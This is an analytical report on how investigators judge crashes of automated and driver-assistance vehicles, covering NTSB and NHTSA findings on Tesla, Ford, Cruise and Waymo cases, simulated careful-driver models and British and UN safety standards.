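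The explanation in the filing is less complete than its estimate. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), Cruise entered "not reported" in the standard field for the cause of the defect. Cruise wrote that the software mistook the impact for a side impact, but did not explain why the company let a car act on that judgement without checking underneath or waiting for remote staff. The recall also leaves out the late braking and the lost tracking before the impact. The update would have prevented the dragging, but nothing in the filing suggests that it would have prevented the car from hitting her.

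NHTSA had opened a wider investigation on 16 October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. The *ODI Resume* (2025) that closed the investigation covers 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians. Five involved a collision, and three of those caused an injury. The law firm's report repeated Cruise's statement that the October crash was its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. NHTSA does not date the other two injuries, so they contradict that statement only if they happened before the October crash.

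In all five collisions, the Cruise car took evasive action but still hit the pedestrian. NHTSA did not say whether a better system would have avoided the collisions. It closed the investigation in January 2025 because the recall dealt with the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise no longer had any cars on public roads.

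## Fatal crashes that repeat under driver assistance

Investigators can reconstruct a single crash to find out what went wrong. A second, similar crash gives them some evidence of how often the trigger arises and lets them test their explanation of the first. The clearest example is a pair of crashes in Florida, almost three years apart, in which two Tesla drivers died when their cars drove under lorries crossing the road. Both had switched on Autopilot, a driver assistance system that still required them to watch the road.

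### Williston and Delray Beach

The first crash, near Williston on 7 May 2016, caused the death on which Tesla based its 130-million-mile claim. According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), a lorry turned left across a divided highway in front of a Model S travelling at 74 mph. The two drivers could have seen each other for up to 10.4 seconds. Neither the car nor its driver braked or steered, and the underside of the trailer tore off the car's roof.

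Autopilot did not detect the lorry, and Tesla had not designed it to. The car's automatic braking was for vehicles ahead in the same lane. NHTSA surveyed a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its automatic braking systems up to the 2016 model year could stop for crossing traffic.

Autopilot gauged the driver's attention by the force of his hands on the steering wheel. In the 37 minutes it was on during his last trip, it detected his hands for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed seven warnings, six of which progressed to a chime, but touching the wheel was enough to restart the sequence. According to Tesla's manual, the steering feature was for roads with entry and exit ramps and no cross traffic, but the software let him use it on this road.

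The second crash happened in Delray Beach on 1 March 2019. NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes a lorry that slowed at a stop sign but did not stop, then crossed a highway at about 11 mph. A Model 3 travelling at 69 mph hit the side of the trailer, went underneath and lost its roof. Again, neither the car nor the driver braked. Consumer Reports noted that the driver had turned on Autopilot only 10 seconds before the crash. *Latest Fatal Tesla Crash Involves Autopilot System* (Levin, 2019) reported that the driver's hands were off the wheel for the last eight seconds.

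The crashes match in the type of road, the crossing lorry that failed to give way, the speed, the lack of braking and the way the driver died. But Tesla had changed Autopilot between the crashes. After a September 2016 update, the first warning above 45 mph came after two or three minutes without hands on the wheel. Some drivers had previously had up to five minutes. Drivers who needed three warnings now lost the steering feature for an hour or until they restarted the car. Tesla had also moved to new hardware, with more cameras and its own image-recognition software.

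These differences help narrow down the explanation. Old sensors and long intervals between warnings, the most striking feature of the car's log, might explain the Williston crash but not the one in Delray Beach, where the car had newer sensors and the driver's hands had been off the wheel for only eight seconds. A warning timed in minutes would have come too late for him, and so would one timed to the 15-second limit that a United Nations body had adopted for lane-keeping systems.

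By the second crash, Autopilot still did not brake for a lorry crossing its path, and drivers could still use it on roads where lorries cross. These are the best candidates for a shared design fault. In both crashes the lorry driver also failed to give way, which kills people in cars without automation too.

### What the second crash adds

A second crash adds less statistical evidence than it may seem to. The Williston crash cannot count towards the rate of crossing-lorry deaths, because people defined that category in response to it. The count has to start after Williston, so by March 2019 it stood at one.

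Suppose drivers covered a billion miles on Autopilot between the two crashes. If such fatal crashes happened once every 10 billion miles, the chance of exactly one in that distance would be 9%. If they happened once every billion miles, it would be 37%. The Delray Beach crash therefore multiplies the odds of the higher rate over the lower one by about four. That should shift someone's opinion about the rate, but it would not settle a disagreement about it.

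The Delray Beach crash is much stronger evidence about the design, because the NTSB had described the weakness 18 months earlier. In 2017 it recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers restrict their systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find a better way to sense whether drivers were paying attention. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to check the restrictions. If Tesla had kept Autopilot off roads with cross traffic, the Delray Beach driver could not have switched it on there.

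The NTSB's second report was more critical than its first. In both, the board gave the probable cause as the lorry driver's failure to give way combined with the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on automation. After Williston, it said that Autopilot's design had contributed to the driver's overreliance, but after Delray Beach it said that the design had contributed to the crash itself, as had Tesla's failure to limit where drivers could use the system. It also named NHTSA as a contributor for not developing the checks, a step that IMPO's *NTSB Blames Drivers, Tesla, Lax Regulations in Florida Crash* called unusual.

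### Mountain View and the inattentive driver

Between the two Florida crashes, Walter Huang died on a freeway in Mountain View, California. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* found that Autopilot had steered his Model X out of its lane and into the paved wedge between the freeway and an exit ramp. The car hit the end of a concrete barrier at about 71 mph. Huang did not react, probably because he was playing a game on his phone.

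| | Williston, 2016 | Mountain View, 2018 | Delray Beach, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | Highway with cross traffic | Freeway | Highway with cross traffic |
| What Autopilot did | Did not brake for a crossing lorry | Steered out of its lane towards a barrier | Did not brake for a crossing lorry |
| What the driver was doing | Not watching, for unknown reasons | Probably playing a phone game | Not watching, hands off the wheel for eight seconds |
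| Probable cause | Lorry driver did not give way; car driver inattentive | Autopilot steered out of the lane; driver distracted | Lorry driver did not give way; car driver inattentive |
| Contributing design faults | Allowed long disengagement and use against Tesla's own guidance | Ineffective monitoring of the driver | Allowed disengagement; no limit on where drivers could use it |

The NTSB put Autopilot's own action in the probable cause only at Mountain View. The difference is reasonable, because at Williston Autopilot failed to do something that an ordinary car of 2015 would not have done either, so it can have contributed to the death only by changing how the driver behaved. At Mountain View it steered the car towards the barrier. Investigators could not say exactly why, but the Christian Science Monitor's *Tesla's Autopilot failed distracted driver, report says* lists their likely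 factors as faded lane lines, bright sunshine and an unusually close vehicle ahead.

Tesla said the crash could have happened only if Huang "was not paying attention to the road", according to The Nation Thailand's *Deadly Tesla crash tied to technology and human failures, NTSB says*. The company says that Autopilot is for assistance and that drivers must be ready to take over at any time. There is good evidence for the factual part of Tesla's position, that an attentive driver could deal with the fault. Days before the crash, Autopilot had steered left towards the same area and Huang had corrected it. He had told relatives that this had happened there several times.

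The same history counts against Tesla, since the car kept making a dangerous error in one place and Huang had to catch it every time. Suppose a commuter meets such an error once each working day and catches 999 out of 1,000. Over 250 working days, the chance of missing at least one is 22%. Nobody can predict when a particular commuter will miss one, but with thousands of such commuters, a manufacturer can be almost certain that some will.

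The NTSB held that Tesla should have designed for this. It concluded that, without better safeguards, people would keep misusing Autopilot and the risk of further crashes would remain. When staff told the board that Tesla had released Autopilot as a "beta" version, still being improved, vice chairman Bruce Landsberg replied that "it's probably pretty foreseeable that somebody's going to have a problem with it". Robert Sumwalt, the chairman, said that Tesla was the only one of the six manufacturers that had not responded to the 2017 recommendations.

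The board repeated those recommendations to Tesla after Mountain View. It asked NHTSA to evaluate where Autopilot could operate safely, to test such systems against common obstacles and to set enforceable standards for monitoring drivers. It also asked phone makers to lock distracting functions while someone is driving. The NTSB thought Huang would probably have survived if California had repaired the cushion at the end of the barrier, which another crash had wrecked 11 days earlier.

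### When inattention is a product of the design

Calling the driver's inattention foreseeable requires evidence that the system encourages it, since people also look at their phones in ordinary cars. The Williston log provides some evidence, because Autopilot once went nearly six minutes without detecting the driver's hands. In a car without automatic steering, nobody could let go of the wheel for that long at 74 mph and stay in the lane. Automatic steering made the habit possible, and hours of uneventful driving would have made it seem safe.

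The Delray Beach crash is weaker evidence on this point. The driver had Autopilot on for only ten seconds, which is too short a time to become complacent, although letting go of the wheel within about two seconds suggests a habit from earlier trips.

Research on other drivers supports the NTSB's view. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) cites an IIHS survey of owners of cars with driver assistance from three manufacturers. The owners said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on, and they believed this was safer than doing them while driving manually. The share who were comfortable treating the system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across manufacturers. Different brands attract different buyers, so design may not explain the whole range. But in another study the NTSB cites, drivers did considerably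 more tasks unrelated to driving with a later system than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer.

Tesla's argument has some merit as a judgement of an individual driver. Someone who has read the warnings, knows about the fault and plays a game anyway has behaved badly, however many others do the same. But it is a poor argument against changing the design, because a company can't choose only attentive customers, while it can change what the car allows them to do. In a statement added to the Williston report, board member Christopher Hart similarly said that very few owners read the owner's manual. He thought the name "Autopilot" made the problem worse.

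### Two Ford crashes in eight days

Ford's BlueCruise already had versions of the two safeguards the NTSB had asked for in 2017. Its hands-free mode works only on motorways that Ford has approved, and a camera tracks the driver's eyes. In early 2024, two Mustang Mach-E cars with the same version of BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles while in hands-free mode, killing three people.

In San Antonio, Texas, on 24 February, one of the Fords hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane of a motorway at night. The Honda's driver died. He had probably drunk very heavily, which may be why he had stopped. The road was straight and lit, and the Ford's driver could have seen the Honda for about 12 seconds. Another driver further ahead had changed lanes in time. The Ford's driver was using the navigation screen to find a charging station, and the car had warned him to look up 29 seconds and eight seconds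 before impact.

BlueCruise gave these warnings after five continuous seconds of looking away. A glance at the road as short as 0.2 seconds reset the timer. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked mostly at the screen and glanced up a few times, very briefly, and the monitoring software classed him as attentive.

The Philadelphia crash, on 3 March, killed two drivers who had stopped in the left lane, one of them apparently to help the other. The Ford was travelling at 72 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit. The NTSB estimated that its driver's blood alcohol was about twice the legal limit. A camera image showed her holding what looked like a phone in front of her, but the software recorded her as looking at the road for the last five seconds before the crash. Newsday reported that prosecutors later charged her with homicide while driving under the influence.

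Neither car braked. Ford had programmed the cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At the longer distances involved, its sensors could mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and needless sudden braking endangers the traffic behind. Ford said its approach was consistent with the rest of the industry. Emergency braking had no such cut-off, but Ford told investigators it did not expect current systems to recognise a stationary car with enough confidence in conditions like these. In Philadelphia, the sensors identified the stopped car 0.4 seconds before the impact.

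But Ford allowed hands-free driving at up to 80 mph. Between 65 and 80 mph, a driver could have both hands off the wheel while the cruise control would not respond to a stopped car, and the owner's manual did not mention this limit. The main protection left was the driver's attention, and in both crashes the driver-monitoring system had detected no problem in the last five seconds before the crash. Ford argues, according to Newsday, that BlueCruise is not fully autonomous and that it monitors drivers to make sure they pay attention.

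NTSB gave the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes. It attributed the San Antonio driver's distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise, and the Philadelphia driver's failure to respond to both distraction and alcohol. NTSB listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the stationary car as a contributing factor in San Antonio. For Philadelphia, it listed only the driver's speed and Ford's failure to limit it, so the formal findings omit the clearest similarity between the crashes, which is that neither system responded to a stationary car.

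The board recommended that Ford keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, set tighter limits on speeding, add up short glances away from the road, and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone. It asked NHTSA to require similar monitoring from every manufacturer.

Ford found out about the first crash on 8 March, after the second had happened, when staff saw a post by the San Antonio driver on an owners' forum. It therefore could not have learned from the first crash in time to prevent the second. The NTSB concluded that NHTSA's database of driver assistance crashes is probably incomplete, so other crashes of the same kind may be missing from it.

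### Katy: who was controlling the car

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 sped off the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, and into a house, killing a 76-year-old woman inside. Fortune (2026) reported that the driver told police he had the self-driving software on. He meant Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which despite its name is a driver assistance system. ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026) described the car as "using an automated driving feature", while The Straits Times' *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (2026) said only that it was reportedly doing so. By then NHTSA had opened a special crash investigation.

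Four days after the crash, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gave a different account, writing that the driver had overridden the system by pressing the accelerator all the way down. Transport Topics (2026) reported this as a statement that the system was not engaged. The NTSB opened its own investigation the next day, with Tesla and the county sheriff's office as parties.

On 15 July, the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) supported Tesla on the main point. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving, then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car crashed at more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

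The early reports that the system was on and Tesla's statement that the driver overrode it were both accurate, but either could mislead by itself. Someone who knew only that a Tesla under driver assistance had hit a building without stopping might have grouped Katy with crashes in which the software missed an obstacle. The pedal data show that the driver was demanding full power, which puts the crash in a different category. It still belongs in NHTSA's crash reports, because a fatal crash is reportable if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Counting those reports therefore can't replace checking what the driver and the system were each doing.

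Investigators need to establish which features were on, what the driver did with the pedals and wheel, and what the software was commanding before they can judge whether the software should have behaved differently. After a fatal Tesla crash near Spring, Texas, in 2021, NTSB (2021) took a similar car to the site to test whether Autopilot could have been on. The cruise control engaged there, but the automatic steering did not.

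Covering Katy, a local news site, says the NTSB's preliminary findings on the Katy crash "independently corroborate" Tesla's account. The findings show that Tesla did not misreport the recording, but both accounts probably rely on the same data from the car. Security footage separately confirms the car's path. The data and footage do not explain why the driver pressed the accelerator. He may have mistaken it for the brake, been ill or done it deliberately. The findings also do not settle whether a car should allow full power on a short street that ends at a house. Prosecutors charged the driver with manslaughter on 1 July, two weeks before the NTSB published the findings, which do not give a probable cause.

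### Do the crashes share a failure mode?

Whether two crashes share a failure mode depends on how broadly one describes it. The five driver assistance crashes that involved no such override can be grouped in several ways:

| Description of the failure | Crashes that fit |
|---|---|
| Did not brake for a lorry crossing its path | Williston, Delray Beach |
| Steered out of its lane towards a barrier | Mountain View |
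| Did not brake for a stationary vehicle in its lane above 65 mph | San Antonio, Philadelphia |
| Worked on roads for which the maker had not designed it | Williston, Delray Beach |
| Let a driver stop paying attention | All five |

A practical test is whether a single repair would have prevented every crash in the group. Keeping Autopilot off roads with cross traffic would have made it unavailable at Williston and Delray Beach, but not on the freeway at Mountain View. Better braking for stationary vehicles might have helped in both Ford crashes. The last row is broad enough to support a rule on monitoring drivers, but the repairs would still differ. A system that added up short glances away from the road would have detected the San Antonio driver's inattention, but the Philadelphia driver's eyes appeared to be on the road.

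As when sorting a fleet's deaths by situation, choosing the description after seeing the crashes can make a coincidence look like a convincing pattern. NHTSA has opened nearly 50 special investigations of Tesla crashes involving driver assistance since 2016. Suppose 50 unrelated crashes are each described by ten yes-or-no details, such as whether it was dark or whether the driver was over 40, and each detail is equally likely to be yes or no. Two crashes will agree on five details on average. But 50 crashes make 1,225 pairs, and by chance about 13 of them would agree on at least nine details, including about one that would agree on all ten.

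The best protection against mistaking chance similarities for a pattern is to define the pattern from the mechanism, then apply it to crashes that played no part in the definition. The Delray Beach crash meets this standard because the NTSB had already explained the danger of using Autopilot where it could not handle crossing traffic. The two Ford crashes partly meet it. The NTSB described their shared circumstances, a stationary vehicle, motorway speed and darkness, only after both had happened, but Ford had set the 65 mph cut-off before either crash, for unrelated reasons. Darkness is weaker evidence of a common cause, since many fatal crashes happen at night in any kind of car.

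A proper test would also include cases in which nobody died. When an attentive driver brakes for the lorry or steers back into the lane, the failure does not appear in the crash record, as happened each time Huang corrected his car. Manufacturers can search their data for these interventions. If Autopilot drivers often had to brake at the last moment for crossing lorries, that would be far better evidence of a common failure than two deaths, and it would be available before the second death.

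## Comparing the crash with what a careful driver would have done

After a crash, analysts can also simulate an attentive human driver in the same situation and estimate whether that driver would have avoided the collision or hit less hard. If the simulated driver does no better than the automated car, slow reactions probably don't explain the crash. If the simulated driver stops well short of a collision, the car has a weakness worth finding, even if its fleet has a good crash rate.

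This comparison can be made after a single crash, without billions of miles of driving. But somebody has to define the careful driver, and the result can depend on details of the definition.

### Simulating a human driver

Analysts start from a reconstruction of the crash and change only the driver, replacing the software with a model of a careful human. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash used the same method but changed only the braking system. The model sets when the driver reacts and how hard the driver brakes or swerves, and analysts use mechanics to calculate the speed at impact.

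Waymo's best-known driver model, NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on the conflict"), represents a driver who is sober, awake and already looking at the danger. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues point out in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (released by Waymo in 2022 and published by SAE International in 2026) that no real driver is always this attentive. NIEON's reactions are therefore a harder standard to meet than the average driver's.

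The model driver begins by expecting, for example, that the car ahead will keep moving. Analysts mark by hand when the first evidence against this expectation appears and when that evidence becomes unmistakable. A statistical model, fitted to recordings of real drivers, estimates a response time from the interval between the two moments. The driver then brakes, reaching a deceleration of 0.85 g in just over a quarter of a second, and may also swerve.

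Small differences in response time can determine whether a car hits a pedestrian, and how fast. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 65 feet ahead of a car travelling at 30 mph. With NIEON's braking, a driver who starts to brake after half a second stops just short of the pedestrian. If the driver starts to brake after three-quarters of a second, the car hits the pedestrian at about 16 mph, and if after a full second, at about 23 mph. Real drivers' response times vary by at least this much, but NIEON uses a single response time for each situation.

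NIEON also takes over only once the conflict has begun, at the speed the automated car was already going. It therefore tests emergency reactions but cannot test whether a careful driver would have avoided the emergency by slowing down earlier.

### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

*Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reports how Waymo's software drove in simulations of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, where the company ran driverless taxis. Chandler had 107 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017. The researchers obtained records for 92 of them, and an outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 without knowing who wanted the work or why.

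The software could replace only the driver of an ordinary passenger vehicle, so the researchers did not replace motorcyclists, pedestrians, cyclists or lorry drivers. They also left out drivers on roads that Waymo's maps did not cover or where the speed limit was above 45 mph. That left 72 crashes and 91 drivers, whom they replaced one at a time.

In 52 simulations the software replaced the "initiator", the driver whose unexpected move began the conflict, for example by running a red light. In the other 39 it replaced the "responder", who had to react. A Waymo that kept to the speed limit might have reached the spot after the danger had passed, so the researchers adjusted its timing until the two vehicles would collide if neither reacted. The other vehicle never braked or swerved, which made the test harder. The researchers ran each simulation five times and kept the worst result.

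| Driver replaced | Simulations | Avoided by ordinary driving | Avoided by urgent braking or steering | Less severe collision | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 20 | 12 | 4 | 3 |

The software avoided every crash in the initiator's role and 82% in the responder's role. Three of the crashes it did not avoid were unchanged, and in all three another vehicle ran into the back of the Waymo. The other four were less severe, and each involved an oncoming or crossing vehicle that turned left in front of the Waymo. The impact speed fell from 39 to 13 mph in one of these four, but only from 43 to 35 mph in another.

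The drivers who started these crashes had run red lights, drifted off the road or turned across traffic without a safe gap, and the 100% result mostly confirms that the software does not drive that way. A car that obeys signals and stays in its lane avoids starting such crashes almost by definition. This is a real benefit, because such driving kills many people. But the human crashes in Chandler include none of the mistakes that only software makes, such as when Uber's software lost track of a pedestrian in Tempe by repeatedly reclassifying her.

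The 82% has a different weakness. The researchers chose crashes that the original drivers had failed to avoid, so it is easy to do better than those drivers. Suppose that human drivers avoid nine out of ten dangerous conflicts and fail in the tenth because they happened to glance away. Fatal crash records contain only the tenth, and another person of the same ability, placed in those crashes, would avoid most of them.

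NIEON helps to correct for this. Apart from the three rear-end crashes and the 20 that ordinary driving prevented, there were 16 conflicts in which the software had to brake hard or swerve. In their later paper, Scanlon and colleagues report that Waymo's software avoided 12 of these and NIEON avoided 10. If NIEON had taken over in every conflict, it would have avoided 30 of the 39 responder crashes, or 77%. An attentive person who had approached as carefully as the Waymo did could therefore have achieved most of the 82%. The software reduced the estimated risk of serious injury in the 16 conflicts by 93%, compared with 84% for NIEON. Both results favour the software, but a difference of two crashes is too small to show that it is better than NIEON.

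Replaying a crash also requires assumptions about details nobody recorded. The reconstructions came mostly from police files and left out nearly all the surrounding traffic, which might have hidden a vehicle or blocked an escape route. The simulated sensors performed normally, though real ones might sometimes perform worse. The researchers acknowledge that the software narrowly avoided some intersection crashes, so slightly different speeds or positions could have changed the outcome.

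Waymo supplements these crashes with a much larger set of invented and recorded conflicts. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. To check their coverage, Waymo reviewed 419 simulated collisions based on moments when test drivers had taken over. In each, the software would have been responding to another road user's actions. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of the collisions, about a quarter, which suggests that even a very large set leaves gaps. Waymo then added more scenarios.

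In a simulation of one fatal Chandler crash, the injury risk with NIEON was slightly higher than in the real crash because NIEON takes its starting speed from the simulated Waymo. The Waymo approached at the speed limit, while the original driver had approached at just under it, and NIEON could not brake enough to make up the difference.

### A child outside a school in Santa Monica

The same assumption mattered more in the Santa Monica crash of 23 January 2026, in which a driverless Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school. She reported minor injuries and did not need to be taken to hospital.

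According to Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026), the software detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind a tall SUV, and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Waymo estimated that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. *Waymo says it built a better benchmark for comparing robotaxis to humans* (2026) reports that this estimate came from Waymo's earlier model.

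A small difference in reaction time could explain the gap between 6 and 14 mph. If the car and the human both braked as NIEON does, the human would have started only about a quarter of a second later. Software could plausibly react that much faster than a person. But Waymo's announcement gives no response time or margin of error for the human. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account, confirms the 17 mph but gives no speed at impact.

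The more important assumption is that a careful driver would also have been driving at 17 mph. When a car brakes steadily, the square of its speed falls by the same amount with every foot it travels. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces the square by 253 (17² − 6²), and the square root of 253 is 15.9. If the Waymo had started braking at the same spot from 15.9 mph or less, it would have stopped before reaching her. For the simulated human, who slows from 17 to 14 mph, the same calculation gives just under 10 mph. The true figure for the human is somewhat higher, because a slower car travels less far before its driver reacts.

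These rough figures take the reported speeds as exact and assume that the girl would have appeared at the same distance from a slower car. Still, driving 2 mph slower might have prevented the collision, while Waymo's quicker reaction only made it less severe.

At about 8.30 am, the Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school, and five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. According to NTSB, which had video from a school camera and the Waymo, the girl got out of the last vehicle and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. NHTSA had earlier described the SUV as double-parked and noted other children and a crossing guard nearby. On either account, a careful driver would have had good reason to expect a child to step out, and so to slow down.

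The recorded speed does not show that the Waymo broke a speed limit. The limit at the crash site was 25 mph. A 15 mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier, but a car accelerating gently could have gone from 15 to 17 mph between the end of that zone and the point where it braked. A careful driver, however, would be guided by the queue and the children as well as by the signs.

Waymo's case has some merit. Police told Axios that the girl had crossed outside a crosswalk and away from the guard (*Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school*, 2026). Some real drivers would have passed the queue faster than 17 mph, or been looking elsewhere, and would have hit her harder than Waymo's simulated human did. The estimate supports the claim that the software reacted well, but not that the car had driven as a careful person would.

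NHTSA opened a defect investigation on 28 January, covering an estimated 3,067 vehicles with the same generation of Waymo's system. It is examining whether the car showed "appropriate caution" near the school, how Waymo intends its cars to behave there, and what the car did after the impact. The NTSB is investigating separately and has not published a probable cause. Both investigations were still open in June 2026.

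That month, Waymo (2026) announced a newer model, the Reference Driver, which it says represents a careful and competent person. The model continually updates its predictions of what other road users will do and selects braking, swerving or both. Waymo says it can also represent a driver who anticipates a risk and avoids the conflict altogether. The Santa Monica estimate did not account for this kind of anticipation.

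The published tests do not yet show how well it would do that near a school. *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with people in three situations, none involving a pedestrian: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car pulling out from a side road. The researchers tuned the model by hand on the first two situations and left its settings unchanged for the third, where it still closely matched human behaviour. This is encouraging evidence that it can handle new conflicts between vehicles. Four of the seven authors worked for Waymo, but the company has released the code for non-commercial research, so outsiders can test the model.

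### Koopman's case against relying on averages

In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman calls NIEON "simplistic" because it covers only what happens once a conflict is visible. He wants evaluators to ask whether the car had already slowed for a risky setting, such as a chaotic crowd of pedestrians. He argues more broadly that a fleet can kill fewer people than human drivers do and still drive unacceptably in particular situations.

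Koopman imagines that every car in the US becomes automated overnight and annual deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a school crosswalk, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. He uses this scenario, which he does not expect to happen, to show that people care about who dies and how, as well as how many.

Like the case of the rupturing airbags, the example is a persuasive argument for a repair, but a weaker one for returning to human driving, which would mean another 30,000 deaths a year in this imaginary country.

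Koopman instead proposes a set of minimum standards, all of which a fleet must meet. They include causing no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, driving defensively at least as well as a competent commercial driver, not transferring substantial risk to groups such as pedestrians, and avoiding behaviour for which a human driver could lose their licence. He calls the last standard "non-negligence", though whether a company is legally negligent is a separate question. He doesn't demand perfection, but a very low death rate cannot make up for failing another standard.

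In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman also predicts that after each serious crash, people will ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. He argues that a human might have braked about as late as Cruise's car did in its San Francisco crash, but that no reasonable driver would have set off again with a person underneath. He expects the public to find the second failure much harder to forgive.

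That may be right about public opinion, but it is a poor way to judge a crash, because most people think they drive better than average and already know how the crash ended. A simulation at least requires the analyst to state how quickly the imagined driver would have reacted.

The main reply to Koopman is that disqualifying automated vehicles for any such failure could lead to more deaths than it prevents. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a blog post of December 2025, quotes a neurosurgeon who sees a "public health imperative" to expand automated driving quickly. The neurosurgeon notes that doctors stop a trial early when a treatment works so well that withholding it would be unethical. Kalra and Groves's work on the harm from delaying automated vehicles supports this conclusion.

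Schneier also quotes an author who draws the opposite lesson from medicine, arguing that regulators would have halted a drug trial after so many deaths. This overlooks that trial monitors compare deaths among treated and untreated patients. The analogy is stronger on consent and individual harm. Patients agree to join a trial, but pedestrians do not agree to share the road with a new driving system. Researchers must also investigate serious harm to a single patient, even if the treatment works well on average.

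How much harm a delay does depends on the remedy. Suppose automated cars drive 10 billion miles a year at half the human rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so 60 people die instead of 120. Two of the 60 die because of a single fault, in crashes that any careful driver would have avoided. Taking the cars off the road for six months would prevent one death from that fault. But if people drove the same miles, about 60 would die in those six months instead of 30. Repairing the software while the cars keep driving, or keeping them away from the situations that trigger the fault, would avoid most of those extra deaths.

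The reply is therefore a strong argument against grounding a whole fleet that is known to be much safer, but not against demanding a repair. It also depends on the fleet actually saving lives, which is likely for Waymo, although its fatal crashes alone do not yet prove it. A company that has driven only a few million miles cannot use Waymo's record to excuse its own crashes.

### Careful and competent drivers in British and UN rules

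Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 includes both a standard of driving and an overall comparison of road safety. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which officials will use in deciding whether a vehicle can safely drive itself. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

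This standard is higher than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. British law defines careless driving as driving below the standard of a competent and careful driver, and courts apply that test to what a particular person did. The Act instead refers to a level of safety, which could mean a crash rate, good conduct in each situation, or both. The choice matters because a fleet could match careful drivers' crash rate while occasionally doing something none of them would do.

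A crash rate for careful drivers is also hard to calculate. For example, removing crashes that involved phones from the human total does not show how many crashes there would be if drivers put their phones away. Scanlon and colleagues cite research which found that drivers who were not using a phone were more likely to do something else distracting. The corrected rate would therefore be lower than the rate drivers would actually have without their phones.

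The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised vehicles. Much like the NTSB, their job is to identify and reduce risks rather than to establish blame or liability. They can therefore investigate why a car did not slow near a school without first deciding who should pay or face prosecution.

The Act became law in May 2024, but its main provisions depend on further regulations. The government asked for evidence on the safety principles in June 2025 and said it aimed to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027. It planned to allow pilots of driverless taxi and bus services from spring 2026 under a separate permit scheme. On that timetable, the full system for authorising vehicles is not yet operating in December 2026.

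UN Regulation 157 already applies a similar standard to a narrower technology, automated lane keeping systems, which are Level 3 systems for motorways and similar roads. The regulation took effect in January 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), and amendments in force since January 2023 allow up to 130 km/h (81 mph). Countries that apply the regulation use it to approve vehicles before sale, but the US does not apply it.

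The regulation uses models of a competent and careful driver to decide which collisions a system can reasonably be expected to prevent. In one model, when another car cuts in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g. If the other car is travelling 20 km/h (12 mph) slower, this driver needs a gap of about 10 metres (33 feet) to avoid hitting it, so the system must also avoid the collision when the gap is longer than that.

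With fixed numbers, a manufacturer and a regulator can calculate the same answer before any crash. Scanlon and colleagues object that real response times depend on how a situation develops, so a fixed time that suits one conflict may be wrong for another. For cars cutting in on a motorway, a clear rule may be worth that inaccuracy. The model is of little use in a case like Santa Monica, because the regulation allows these systems to operate only on roads where pedestrians and cyclists are prohibited.

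## How regulators decide whether a failure is a defect

The US does not require approval before sale, as UN Regulation 157 does. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which contain little about how software should drive. NHTSA therefore deals with most problems in automated vehicles once the vehicles are in use, by deciding whether a failure is a safety-related defect.

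The test comes from a 1966 statute. It defines "defect" almost circularly, as including any defect in a vehicle's performance, construction, components or materials. It defines safety more usefully, as protection of the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents, and of death or injury when accidents happen. If a manufacturer refuses to recall its vehicles, the government has to prove in court that the vehicles have a defect and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk. Courts settled much of what "defect" and "unreasonable risk" mean in lawsuits over General Motors vehicles in the 1970s.

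### How many failures are enough

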